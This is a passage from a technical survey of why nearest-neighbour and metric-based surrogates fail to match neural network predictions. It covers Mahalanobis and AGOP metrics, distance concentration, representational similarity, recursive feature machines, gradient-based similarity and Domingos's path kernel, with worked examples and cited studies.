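- ‖a‖² or ‖b‖² between corners of different classes.

The parallelogram law connects them:

‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²).

Suppose every corner's classmate were its nearest neighbour. Both terms on the left would then be smaller than ‖a‖² and ‖b‖², so their sum would be less than ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². This contradicts the law, under which the sum equals 2(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). So no M can make classmates nearest in both classes. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, because a classmate can outweigh two other corners only if it is closer than both.

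The table shows what happens when each corner's label comes from the other three.

| Metric | Same-sign distance² | Mixed-sign distance² | Distances² between classes | Corners classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 8 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First coordinate only | 4 | 4 | 4 and 0 | 0 of 4 |
| A = (1, −1) | 0 | 16 | 4 and 4 | 2 of 4 |

The last metric is as good as any, since the proof allows at most one class to succeed.

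A small network, however, can compute the rule with two hidden ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), because h₁ + h₂ − 1 is 1 for same-sign corners and −1 for mixed-sign ones. Gradient descent readily learns the rule when the hidden layer has a few more units than this.

The hidden layer also allows a metric to group both classes correctly, which no metric can do on the inputs. The layer sends the same-sign corners to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both mixed-sign corners to (0, 0). Euclidean distance still fails for the same-sign class, because those two points are closer to (0, 0) than to each other. But a map with the single row (1, 1) sends both same-sign corners to 2 and both mixed-sign corners to 0.

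Storing examples densely enough removes the problem even when distances are measured between the inputs. Suppose that every query and every stored example lies less than 0.5 from a corner, and that every corner has at least one stored example nearby. Points at the same corner are then less than 1 apart, and points at different corners are more than 1 apart, so plain Euclidean distance always finds a neighbour of the right class. However, the number of examples needed to cover every corner grows quickly with the number of coordinates. The version of XOR with 20 coordinates, in which the class depends on whether the number of negative signs is even, has 1,048,576 corners.

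### Distances that change with position

Wilson points out that a network's learned measure of distance changes with position in the input space. For example, a single sigmoid unit with the output 1/(1 + exp(−10x)) has a slope of 2.5 at x = 0 and about 0.00045 at x = 1. The same small step in x therefore changes the output about 5,500 times as much at x = 0 as at x = 1, so a metric with one fixed weight on x can't describe the unit's sensitivity at both points.

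In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks using the matrix g = JᵀJ, where J contains the derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to the network's inputs. A tiny step δ in the input moves the representation by a squared distance of δᵀgδ, so g is a metric matrix for raw inputs, but it varies from input to input. The square root of its determinant measures how much the layer magnifies a small region.

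In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the magnification was largest near decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. In the CIFAR-10 network, this contrast increased with depth. For a ReLU network, the metric g is constant within each region where the network is linear and changes from one region to the next. It is constant everywhere only in networks without nonlinear units. The evidence for deep networks comes from lines and planes between a few images, and most points on them are unrealistic blends.

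These results are a problem for using one M on raw inputs, but not necessarily for using one M on the last hidden layer. In a network with two classes and a linear final layer, the prediction depends on only one direction in the last hidden layer, and that direction is the same for every input.

One remedy is to let M vary between inputs. Touza tested this on the artificial task in which one feature acts as a switch, determining which of two others decides the label. The method placed four anchor points among the training examples, learned feature weights for each, and blended them according to a query's distance from the anchors. The two features had average weights of 13.95 and 5.95 on one side of the switch, and 5.20 and 14.99 on the other. Accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 91.4% for the best single set of weights.

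The advantage disappeared when Touza added irrelevant features. With four, the varying metric fell to 88.2%, and with eight, to 83.1%, while the single set of weights stayed above 90%. The learned weights no longer switched clearly between the two sides. With eight irrelevant features, the varying metric had 66 parameters to fit, six times as many as the single set. On the 13 public datasets, the varying metric beat Euclidean distance by 7.0 percentage points on one and 4.6 on another, but its average rank was no better than that of the single-matrix methods.

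Bellet and colleagues likewise report that local metrics greatly outperform single ones on some problems, but they use more time and memory. *Parametric Local Metric Learning for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2012) notes that if each point has its own matrix, the distance from x to y can differ from the distance from y to x, so the result is not a proper metric.

Mistakes caused by using a single M everywhere tend to concentrate in certain regions and disappear when more stored examples fill those regions. One can test for this cause by dividing the stored examples into clusters, fitting a separate M in each, and comparing the results with those from matrices fitted to random groups of the same sizes. The random groups have as few examples per matrix, so any advantage for the clusters must come from grouping examples by position.

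### Variance and importance

As the four-point example showed, we can't tell from the covariance which directions a network uses, so a Mahalanobis distance can weight them wrongly with or without shrinkage. Suppose a layer has two principal directions with variances 1.99 and 0.01. Whitening gives them weights of 0.5 and 100, while shrinkage with λ = 0.5 gives them 0.67 and 1.98. Shrinkage therefore gives the second direction too little weight if the network relies on it, while whitening makes that direction contribute half of the average squared distance even if the network ignores it.

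In Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier, the directions with the most variance were also the ones that mattered for classification, but this is not true of a network described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). That network was trained to output two features of a list of binary values, an easy one that is a linear function of the inputs and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It learned to output both perfectly on new lists, and its final layer computes both linearly from the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

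Those percentages come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which defines the variance a feature explains as the R² of a linear regression that predicts the representations from the feature's value. The paper also confirms that the representations causally affect the network's answers for each feature, so the hard feature's small share of the variance does not mean that the network does not use it.

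We can estimate the effect on a nearest-neighbour rule with a rough calculation in which the easy feature accounts for 50 units of variance, the hard one for 5, and ten irrelevant directions for 4.5 each. Both features take their two values equally often, and the irrelevant directions are independent and Gaussian.

| Contribution to the squared distance | Plain distance | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
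| Easy feature, if it differs | 200 | 4 |
| Hard feature, if it differs | 20 | 4 |
| Irrelevant directions, average | 90 | 20 |
| Irrelevant directions, standard deviation | 40 | 9 |

Under plain distance, a difference in the hard feature adds only half a standard deviation of the noise, so the nearest neighbour will often have the wrong value. Whitening gives the two features equal variance, but it makes the easy feature much harder to distinguish from noise and the hard feature no easier. A good metric would set the ten irrelevant weights to zero, which requires information about the outputs.

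Most of the imbalance has two causes. First, networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Second, nonlinear features can be computed in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads their variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. These biases also make comparisons between networks misleading. When Lampinen and colleagues compared distances between representations, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

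*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine similarity between two tokens' representations in a language model into one contribution per coordinate, and finds that a few "rogue" coordinates account for most of it. For example, if 767 coordinates vary independently around zero with variance 1 and one more is always close to 50, any two representations have a cosine similarity of about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77, even if they have nothing else in common. Euclidean distance is unaffected in this case because the constant coordinate cancels.

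*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) studied 19 text encoders and found that outlier coordinates caused the performance gap between similarity measures, which it tested by removing them. But the network may still need these coordinates, because the paper also cites earlier work in which removing outlier coordinates from BERT harmed the model.

The direct test is to shift representations by one standard deviation along each principal direction, run the rest of the network, and compare the size of the change in output with that direction's share of the average squared distance. Relative to their share, directions that change the output a lot need more weight and those that change it little need less.

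### Too few examples

A metric with the right target and a suitable form can still be wrong if it was fitted to too few examples. A full matrix M for p neurons has p(p + 1)/2 free parameters, and restricting it to rank 10 reduces that to 10p − 45.

| Neurons | Diagonal M | Rank 10 | Full M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 595 | 2,080 |
| 640 | 640 | 6,355 | 205,120 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 40,915 | 8,390,656 |

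With 5,000 examples, only the diagonal matrices and the smallest layer have fewer parameters than examples.

Touza proves a bound on the gap between a metric's error on a fresh sample and its true error rate. The bound holds for every metric in the family at once, including one chosen because it did well on that sample. Its main term is approximately

√(D·L/2m),

where D is the number of fitted parameters, m is the number of examples, and L is a logarithm that depends on the allowed size of the weights. With m = 5,000 and L = 15, the term is 0.13 for 11 parameters. It exceeds 1 for more than about 670 parameters, and since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound then guarantees nothing. This doesn't prove that such a metric will overfit, because the bound covers the worst case.

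Parameter counts can also overstate how many examples are needed. *Sample complexity of learning Mahalanobis distance metrics* (2015) derives a bound that depends on how complex a metric is needed for the dataset, measured by the norm of the metric's matrix. If a few moderate weights are enough, fewer examples may be needed. This is one reason to penalise the size of A.

A flexible metric can do worse than no fitting. On 3,000 small images of clothing, reduced to 40 principal components, Touza found that NCA was right on 76.6% and Euclidean distance on 80.2%. A full M has 820 free entries in 40 dimensions, and each fit used 2,400 images. Too little data may not be the only cause, since NCA's metrics also tended to be too sharp.

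When there is too little data to fit M, agreement is much higher on the examples used for fitting than on held-out ones, and fitting M to two random halves of the data gives very different matrices. A learning curve can confirm this by plotting agreement on held-out inputs after M is fitted to a quarter, a half and all of the fitting examples. The pool of voting examples must stay the same throughout, because enlarging it can raise agreement even if M doesn't improve. If the curve has levelled off well below full agreement, more data for fitting won't help.

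### When all distances are nearly equal

Wide layers cause a further problem, distance concentration. A squared distance is a sum of one term per direction. With n independent directions of equal variance, the average of the sum grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. For Gaussian data with variance 1, the average is 2n and the standard deviation is √(8n). The standard deviation divided by the average is therefore √(2/n), which is 0.82 for 3 directions, 0.25 for 32 and 0.08 for 300.

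*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates how similar distances become in high dimensions. Of 10,000 random distances in 300 dimensions, most are close to 25 and none is below 20. A point's nearest neighbour is therefore hardly closer than the rest, and a little noise can change which point is nearest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same effect for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data after standardisation.

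If the variances differ, n in the ratio becomes the effective number of directions, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², where vᵢ is the variance along direction i after applying A. The metric therefore affects how much distances concentrate. The ratio is 0.06 for a whitened layer of 512 neurons and 0.47 for a metric that keeps nine directions of equal variance.

Network representations usually vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which makes the problem less severe. But according to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), even 32 dimensions can reduce the quality of a fast approximate neighbour search. Real representations may well vary along that many directions. Tight, well-separated class clusters also help, because the nearest neighbours then have the right class even if their order within the cluster is almost arbitrary.

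Concentration also produces hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In high dimensions, a point slightly closer than usual to the centre of the data is slightly closer than usual to almost everything. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 contexts of 20 words from each of three text collections. They called a point a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared contexts by Euclidean distance at the last layer, they found hubs among the nearest neighbours of contexts with unrelated meanings.

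Concentration of distances can spoil a soft-kNN surrogate without affecting the network it imitates. A language model predicts by comparing a context with each possible next token, not with other contexts. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni prove that the resulting probabilities don't concentrate unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. These comparisons still produce hubs, but the hubs are common tokens such as "the" and are often correct predictions. On one text collection, Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens.

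One can check for this cause by counting how often each stored example appears among the neighbours of test inputs, and by comparing each test input's nearest distance with its median distance. If a few examples account for most of the neighbours and the two distances are almost equal, a lower-rank metric should raise agreement with the predictions.

### When representations and predictions come apart

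The causes so far concern one network and its surrogate. Two 2025 studies compared pairs of networks and found that two networks can make similar predictions with dissimilar representations, and vice versa.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, study networks that compute each class's score as the dot product of a representation and a vector for that class. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues ask whether this remains approximately true when the probabilities are only close, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities.

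Two networks can make nearly the same predictions even when their representations are very different. In one construction, the representations of each class form a cluster around that class's vector. A second network has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so classes that were next to each other are now far apart. Lengthening the class vectors makes both networks more confident, and the probabilities of all the wrong classes shrink towards zero. The networks' predictions then differ only in which of these negligible probabilities are larger. In one series of such pairs, the KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that are linear transformations of each other, stayed at about 0.001.

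The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with only two units in its last hidden layer, arranged some classes differently. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their canonical correlation was 0.55. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their output distributions were far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

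Matching the scores before the softmax is more informative. The same group's follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves that networks with close enough scores must have representations that are nearly linear transformations of each other. KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee, and only if no class has a very small probability. If every probability is at least 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that the average squared difference between the score vectors is below about 19.

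In another experiment, student networks learned to imitate a teacher network. On an artificial task, students that matched the teacher's probabilities were 99.9% accurate, like the teacher, but had a canonical correlation with it of only 0.58. Students that matched its scores were equally accurate and had a correlation of 0.999.

The other 2025 study, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* by Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, compared networks trained on ImageNet to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. For each pair of networks, it separated the images on which they gave the same answer from those on which they disagreed. By three measures that compare the whole layout of the representations, the networks were more similar on the images where they disagreed, the opposite of what one would expect. Only a local measure, the overlap between each image's ten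 nearest neighbours in the two networks, was lower for those images, and the typical difference was less than one neighbour.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layers. They replaced these layers with newly trained linear classifiers and left the representations unchanged. The networks then agreed more often, although their accuracy fell. Lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, so the increase is good evidence that the original final layers caused the disagreement.

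Only part of this applies to a surrogate for a single network. A vote over a network's own outputs already contains information about its final layer, so two networks with similar representations but different predictions can each have a good surrogate. Distances between representations still can't determine predictions by themselves. The other study's result also applies to surrogates, which can match a network's labels, and even most of its probabilities, without showing how the network arranges its classes. Two metrics that agree equally well with the network may therefore retrieve different neighbours and suggest different explanations. Comparing the surrogate's class scores with the network's is a stricter test, because it includes the differences between unlikely classes.

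### Finding the cause

Several causes can act at once. The range check and the choice of labels are easy to test, so it makes sense to start with them before fitting more flexible metrics.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The vote corrects many of the network's errors | True labels in the fit or the vote | Replace them with network outputs, in one place at a time |
| The vote's outputs span a narrower range than the network's | Averaging with non-negative weights | Measure how far each network output lies outside the stored range |
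| Mistakes concentrate in regions with few stored examples | One matrix for the whole space | Fit M by cluster and compare with random groups of the same sizes |
| Agreement depends strongly on λ, or the vote misses one feature of the output | Variance does not match importance | Shift each direction by one standard deviation and compare the change in output with its share of the distance |
| Agreement is much higher on fitting examples than on held-out ones | Too few examples for the number of parameters | Plot a learning curve with the voting examples fixed |
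| A few stored examples are neighbours of very many queries | Distance concentration | Lower the rank of M and see whether agreement rises |
| Metrics with equal agreement retrieve different neighbours | Predicted labels do not determine the distances | Compare class scores as well as labels |

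## Similarity computed from the network's gradients

A trained network's derivatives show how its output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. Some researchers define similarity from these derivatives, instead of computing M from a covariance matrix or fitting it to labels as NCA does. Two inputs can then count as similar even if they lie far apart.

### The average gradient outer product

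The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of an output f at x, one for each coordinate. Multiplying this column by its own transpose gives a square matrix. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the mean of these matrices over the data:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

AGOP is positive semidefinite, so it can serve as a metric matrix. The squared distance it defines is

(x − y)ᵀM(x − y) = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ(x − y))².

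Each term is the squared change in output that a step of x − y from xᵢ would cause if the slope stayed constant along the step. Two points are close under AGOP if moving a typical data point by the difference between them barely changes the output. For a network with several outputs, M is the sum of the matrices for each output.

In the four-point example, the threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so AGOP has to be computed from a smooth score, such as the first coordinate minus 0.5. The gradient of this score is (1, 0) at every point, so M = diag(1, 0). This metric ignores the second coordinate and matches the network at every query. For a network that uses only the second coordinate, M would be diag(0, 1), even though the covariance is the same.

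Like Mahalanobis distances, AGOP distances survive an invertible change of coordinates that the next layer undoes, because the gradients change to match.

It matters which output we differentiate. If we turn the score s into a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−10s)), the slope at each stored example drops from 1 to 0.066, and M shrinks to diag(0.0044, 0). Here, a lower temperature makes up for the shrinkage. But in a real classifier, some examples are much closer to the decision boundary than others, and they would dominate an AGOP computed from probabilities.

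AGOP is still a single matrix, so it averages over gradients that point in different directions and can lose the differences between them. For f = x₁x₂, a smooth version of the XOR rule, the average over the four corners is the identity matrix, so the resulting distance is Euclidean.

### The first layer's own metric

A fully connected network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W before the first activation function. After this multiplication, the squared distance between inputs x and y is ‖Wx − Wy‖², so WᵀW is a metric matrix that the network already contains. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP). It proposes the same for every later layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input.

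They trained networks to recognise features of faces in photographs and compared the two matrices at the first layer. The correlation was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for stubble and 0.998 for smiling. For networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85.

The simplest proven case has one training example x and first-layer weights W that start at zero. Every step of gradient descent then adds a multiple of xᵀ to each row of W, so WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The network's output depends on the input only through its product with W, so the gradient of the output with respect to the input is a multiple of x, and AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ.

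With more examples the match is only approximate, and part of it would exist without any training. By the chain rule, AGOP equals WᵀCW, where C is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the product of W and the layer's input. If C is close to a multiple of the identity, AGOP is nearly proportional to WᵀW for any W. One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' theorems works this way and holds for any fixed first layer when the later layers are random and extremely wide. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that training produced the match.

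Changing the inputs gives better evidence that AGOP identifies what a network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and its AGOP put the most weight on the eyes. Giving every face in the test set the same person's lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes instead reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

AGOP can also reflect mostly where the training data lie. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study classifiers whose output at each training point xᵢ changes only along the direction of xᵢ. They prove that such classifiers minimise the training loss on sufficiently sparse data, given a limit on the size of their slopes and offsets. Each gradient is then a multiple of xᵢ, so AGOP is a weighted average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, much like a covariance matrix. It gives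 the most weight to the directions in which the data are most spread out, whereas Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the least. In their tests on MNIST digits, the pattern weakened as they added more altered copies of the training images.

### Recursive feature machines

AGOP needs only a predictor with slopes, not a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use this to learn a metric from scratch with an algorithm they call the recursive feature machine (RFM):

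1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel predictor f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K falls with the distance under M. The weights αᵢ, which can be negative, are the solution that makes f match every training label.
3. Compute the AGOP of f over the training data and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The table shows two rounds on the four-point example, with the kernel exp(−d²/10) and target values of −1 for class A and 1 for class B.

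| | M | Squared distance from the query to (0, 0), class A | Squared distance to (1, 1), class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| After one round | [[2.08, 0.56], [0.56, 0.16]] | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| After two rounds | [[3.23, 0.09], [0.09, 0.02]] | 0.20 | 2.04 |

The first predictor rises more steeply along the first coordinate than along the second, so its AGOP defines a metric that gives the first coordinate more weight. The difference in steepness is larger in the next predictor. After one round, the query's nearest neighbour changes from B to A.

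On the 121 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kind of kernel without the updates to M and 79.4% for neural networks. On 12 tasks with faces, the top principal direction of an RFM's M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a neural network's first layer. This compares what the two models are sensitive to in the input, not their predictions. As with NCA, an RFM would have to be fitted to the network's outputs to serve as a surrogate.

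### Modular arithmetic and symmetric data

Addition modulo p, where the sum starts again from 0 after p − 1, is a hard test for any metric. The input is a pair of numbers (a, b), each written as a list of p entries with a single 1 and the rest 0, and the two lists are joined end to end. The squared distance between two different pairs is 2 if they have the same number in the same position and 4 if they don't. Two different pairs with the same sum are always at squared distance 4, because either number and the sum determine the other number. The nearest neighbours of a new pair therefore always have the wrong sum.

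An RFM can still learn the task. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin trained RFMs on a random half of the 3,721 pairs for p = 61, and the RFMs got all the remaining pairs right. The matrix M that an RFM learns here consists of blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Mallinar and colleagues proved in 2025 that such matrices let an RFM add numbers by a Fourier method similar to one that other researchers had found inside a transformer.

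More training data can greatly reduce accuracy. Tomàs and colleagues trained with a Gaussian kernel on every pair except the 61 in which both numbers are the same, such as (5, 5), and accuracy on those 61 was 0%. When they removed one more randomly chosen pair from the training set, accuracy rose to 98%. With a quadratic kernel, they had to remove 200 pairs to reach 91%.

This happens because the training set without the 61 doubles is symmetric, containing (b, a) for every (a, b). The learned M then mainly links each number in the first position with the same number in the second, so the RFM has learned only that swapping the numbers leaves the sum unchanged. Swapping doesn't change a double, so this rule doesn't help the RFM predict its sum. Removing one pair (a, b) at random leaves (b, a) without a partner. Removing (a, b) and (b, a) together didn't help, no matter how many pairs were removed.

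Tomàs and colleagues confirmed this by starting a new RFM from the faulty M and training it on a random half of the pairs for p = 29. The new RFM got a test pair right exactly when its mirror image was in the training set. Breaking the symmetry in the data fixes the problem, but so does starting from an M built on a different symmetry. Most datasets have no such exact symmetry. A practical check is to refit M after removing some examples at random and see whether it changes.

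### Similarity in parameter space

AGOP uses slopes with respect to the input. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use slopes with respect to the network's weights θ. They take a small training step that raises the output at x by ε and measure how far the same step moves the output at x′. To first order, the output at x′ moves by ε times

k(x, x′) = ∇_θf(x) · ∇_θf(x′) / ‖∇_θf(x)‖².

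If k is close to 1, the network can hardly change its answer for one input without changing it for the other. Dividing by ‖∇_θf(x)‖‖∇_θf(x′)‖ instead gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

For a fully connected network, the dot product of two inputs' gradients is a weighted sum, over all neurons, of the product of each neuron's activations for the two inputs. Each weight depends on how strongly the neuron affects the output for both inputs. The sum includes every layer, so this similarity doesn't require choosing one. Charpiat and colleagues also prove that two inputs with the same gradient have the same output if the last layer is linear. The gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the last hidden representation, so inputs with the same gradient also have the same last hidden representation.

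The reverse doesn't hold, and this similarity can count directions that the network ignores. In the four-point network, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Its gradient with respect to the input is (1, 0), but its gradient with respect to the parameters is (x₁, x₂, 1), which doesn't depend on w. The second coordinate counts in full, even though w₂ is zero, because a training step would change w₂. For the query at (0.2, 1.2), the cosine between parameter gradients is 0.89 with (0, 4) and 0.64 with (0, 0), both from class A, and 0.88 with each example of class B.

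This similarity describes well how training on one example changes the network's output for others. Charpiat and colleagues trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using badly aligned examples. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error had fallen from 18 pixels to 3.5, far below the error in the original labels. If a network can't distinguish n examples, the best it can do is predict the average of their labels, which shrinks random errors by a factor of √n. Counting the examples that are highly similar to an input therefore gives an estimate of how much of the noise in its label will cancel.

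### Testing gradient similarities

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 ways of choosing the training example most similar to a test input. One test measures how often that one example belongs to the class that the network predicts for the test input. Another uses a network trained on two large classes, made by merging the original classes at random, and measures how often the chosen example comes from the same original class as the test input. The table shows average scores over image, text and tabular datasets.

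| Similarity | Same class as the prediction | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The cosine between gradients did best on both tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. But its score of 0.996 overstates how well it explains predictions. They used the gradient of the loss, which requires a label, and for each test input they used the network's own prediction as the label. In a linear classifier with two classes, the cosine between two such gradients equals the cosine between the inputs, with its sign reversed if the labels differ. As long as the inputs point in broadly similar directions, the chosen example is certain to have the predicted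 class. Kenny and Keane's contributions have the same advantage.

The test with merged classes is fairer, because the predicted class doesn't reveal the original one. In that test, the lead over the cosine on all hidden layers was only 0.015, much smaller than the variation between experiments. However, that cosine failed a third test, because on two datasets it ranked the training examples in much the same order for a trained network as for a random one, with a correlation above 0.7. It can therefore reflect the data more than the network.

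The dot product performed poorly because training examples with very large gradients scored highest whatever the test input was. Hanawa and colleagues found that it repeatedly ranked the same few training images highest, regardless of class. Influence functions failed for the same reason. Cosine similarity avoids this problem by normalizing the gradients to the same length.

### Signed weights

Soft-kNN can't output anything outside the range of its stored answers, because its weights are never negative. A linear readout has no such limit, although it too is a weighted sum over examples. If we fit it by least squares with a constant term, its output is Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, where

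sᵢ(x) = (1/n)(1 + (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄)),

x̄ is the mean of the stored examples and S is their total covariance. The weights add up to 1, but an example far enough on the opposite side of the mean from the query gets a negative one. For the earlier example with a query at 3, the formula gives exactly the weights −2 and 3 that a soft vote can't produce.

The formula contains S⁻¹, the same matrix as Mahalanobis distance. Here are the weights for the query at (0.2, 1.2) in the four-point example.

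| Stored example | Answer (0 for A, 1 for B) | Soft-kNN, Euclidean, T = 1 | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.310 | 0.525 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.275 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.690 | 0.225 |
| (1, 5) | 1 | 0.000 | −0.025 |
| Output | | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The readout equals the first coordinate at every query, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it always agrees with the network. The signed weights cancel the second coordinate's effect, so the stored answers supply the information about the network that the covariance lacks. This works only where the output is nearly linear in the representation, as at the last hidden layer.

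Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar sum to explain predictions. Suppose that the final layer's weights W minimise the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which can only happen if W is a weighted sum of the training representations hᵢ. The class scores for a query with representation h are then

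Wh = Σᵢ αᵢ(hᵢ · h), with αᵢ = −L′ᵢ/(2λn),

where L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the scores at example i. Training examples with a positive term raise the score of a class, and those with a negative term lower it.

The negative terms can help explain a network's mistakes. In one case, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that most reduced the score for "antelope" contained an antelope and another animal, and were labelled as the other animal. A vote with non-negative weights can show which examples support "deer", but not which ones count against "antelope".

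Yeh and colleagues apply the method to an existing network by refitting its final layer with the penalty to match the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with those outputs was almost 1. This is unsurprising because the original final layer was also linear, and it isn't evidence about how the earlier layers produce h. The weights αᵢ also aren't unique if there are more training examples than neurons. Infinitely many sets of weights then give the same W, and the penalty determines which set is used, so exactly the same predictions could be attributed to different training examples.

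### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extends the sum over examples from the final layer to the whole network. At each training step, example xᵢ pushes the weights along its gradient, with a strength of −L′ᵢ. This moves the output at a query x in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, K_t(x, xᵢ) = ∇_θf(x) · ∇_θf(xᵢ), taken at time t. Adding up these changes over training gives

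f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network. Domingos calls the integral of K_t alone the path kernel K(x, xᵢ). The trained network can then be written as f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by K_t. The result is exact as the step size approaches zero.

Ordinary training uses larger steps and random batches of examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, prove versions for stochastic gradient descent and three popular variants, including Adam. These versions describe the expected output rather than the output of a single run, and their error shrinks as the step size does. The proofs require smooth networks, so strictly speaking they don't cover networks with ReLU units.

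Guo and colleagues also tracked how the similarities change during training. They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a disc just inside it. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance came from both classes. The 100 nearest by the cosine between gradients became more uniform in label during training, and by the end most shared the point's label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, similarities within classes rose while those between classes fell towards zero.

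Inputs unlike the training data didn't fit this pattern. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 formed no distinct clusters for 5 to 9, and letters had uniformly low similarity to the digits. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) also starts from Domingos's theorem. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases but failed on harder tasks.

The formula doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Domingos's. He concludes that a deep network essentially stores its training examples and matches queries against them, which casts doubt on the idea that it discovers new representations. In an ordinary kernel machine, someone chooses the kernel and each example then has one fixed weight. In Domingos's formula, the kernel depends on every set of weights the network had during training, and he acknowledges that each example's weight, aᵢ, depends on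 the query. The kernel therefore includes whatever the network learned about representing its inputs. The large changes in Guo and colleagues' neighbourhoods during training are evidence that the network learned a good deal.

The weights aᵢ can also be undefined, because computing them requires dividing by the path kernel, which can be zero. Suppose training lasts one unit of time, with K_t = 1 and −L′ᵢ = 0.8 in the first half, then K_t = −1 and −L′ᵢ = 0.2 in the second. The example adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the output, but its path kernel is zero, so no finite aᵢ gives the right contribution. Leaving L′ᵢ inside the integral avoids the division, but the similarity then depends on the training labels as well.

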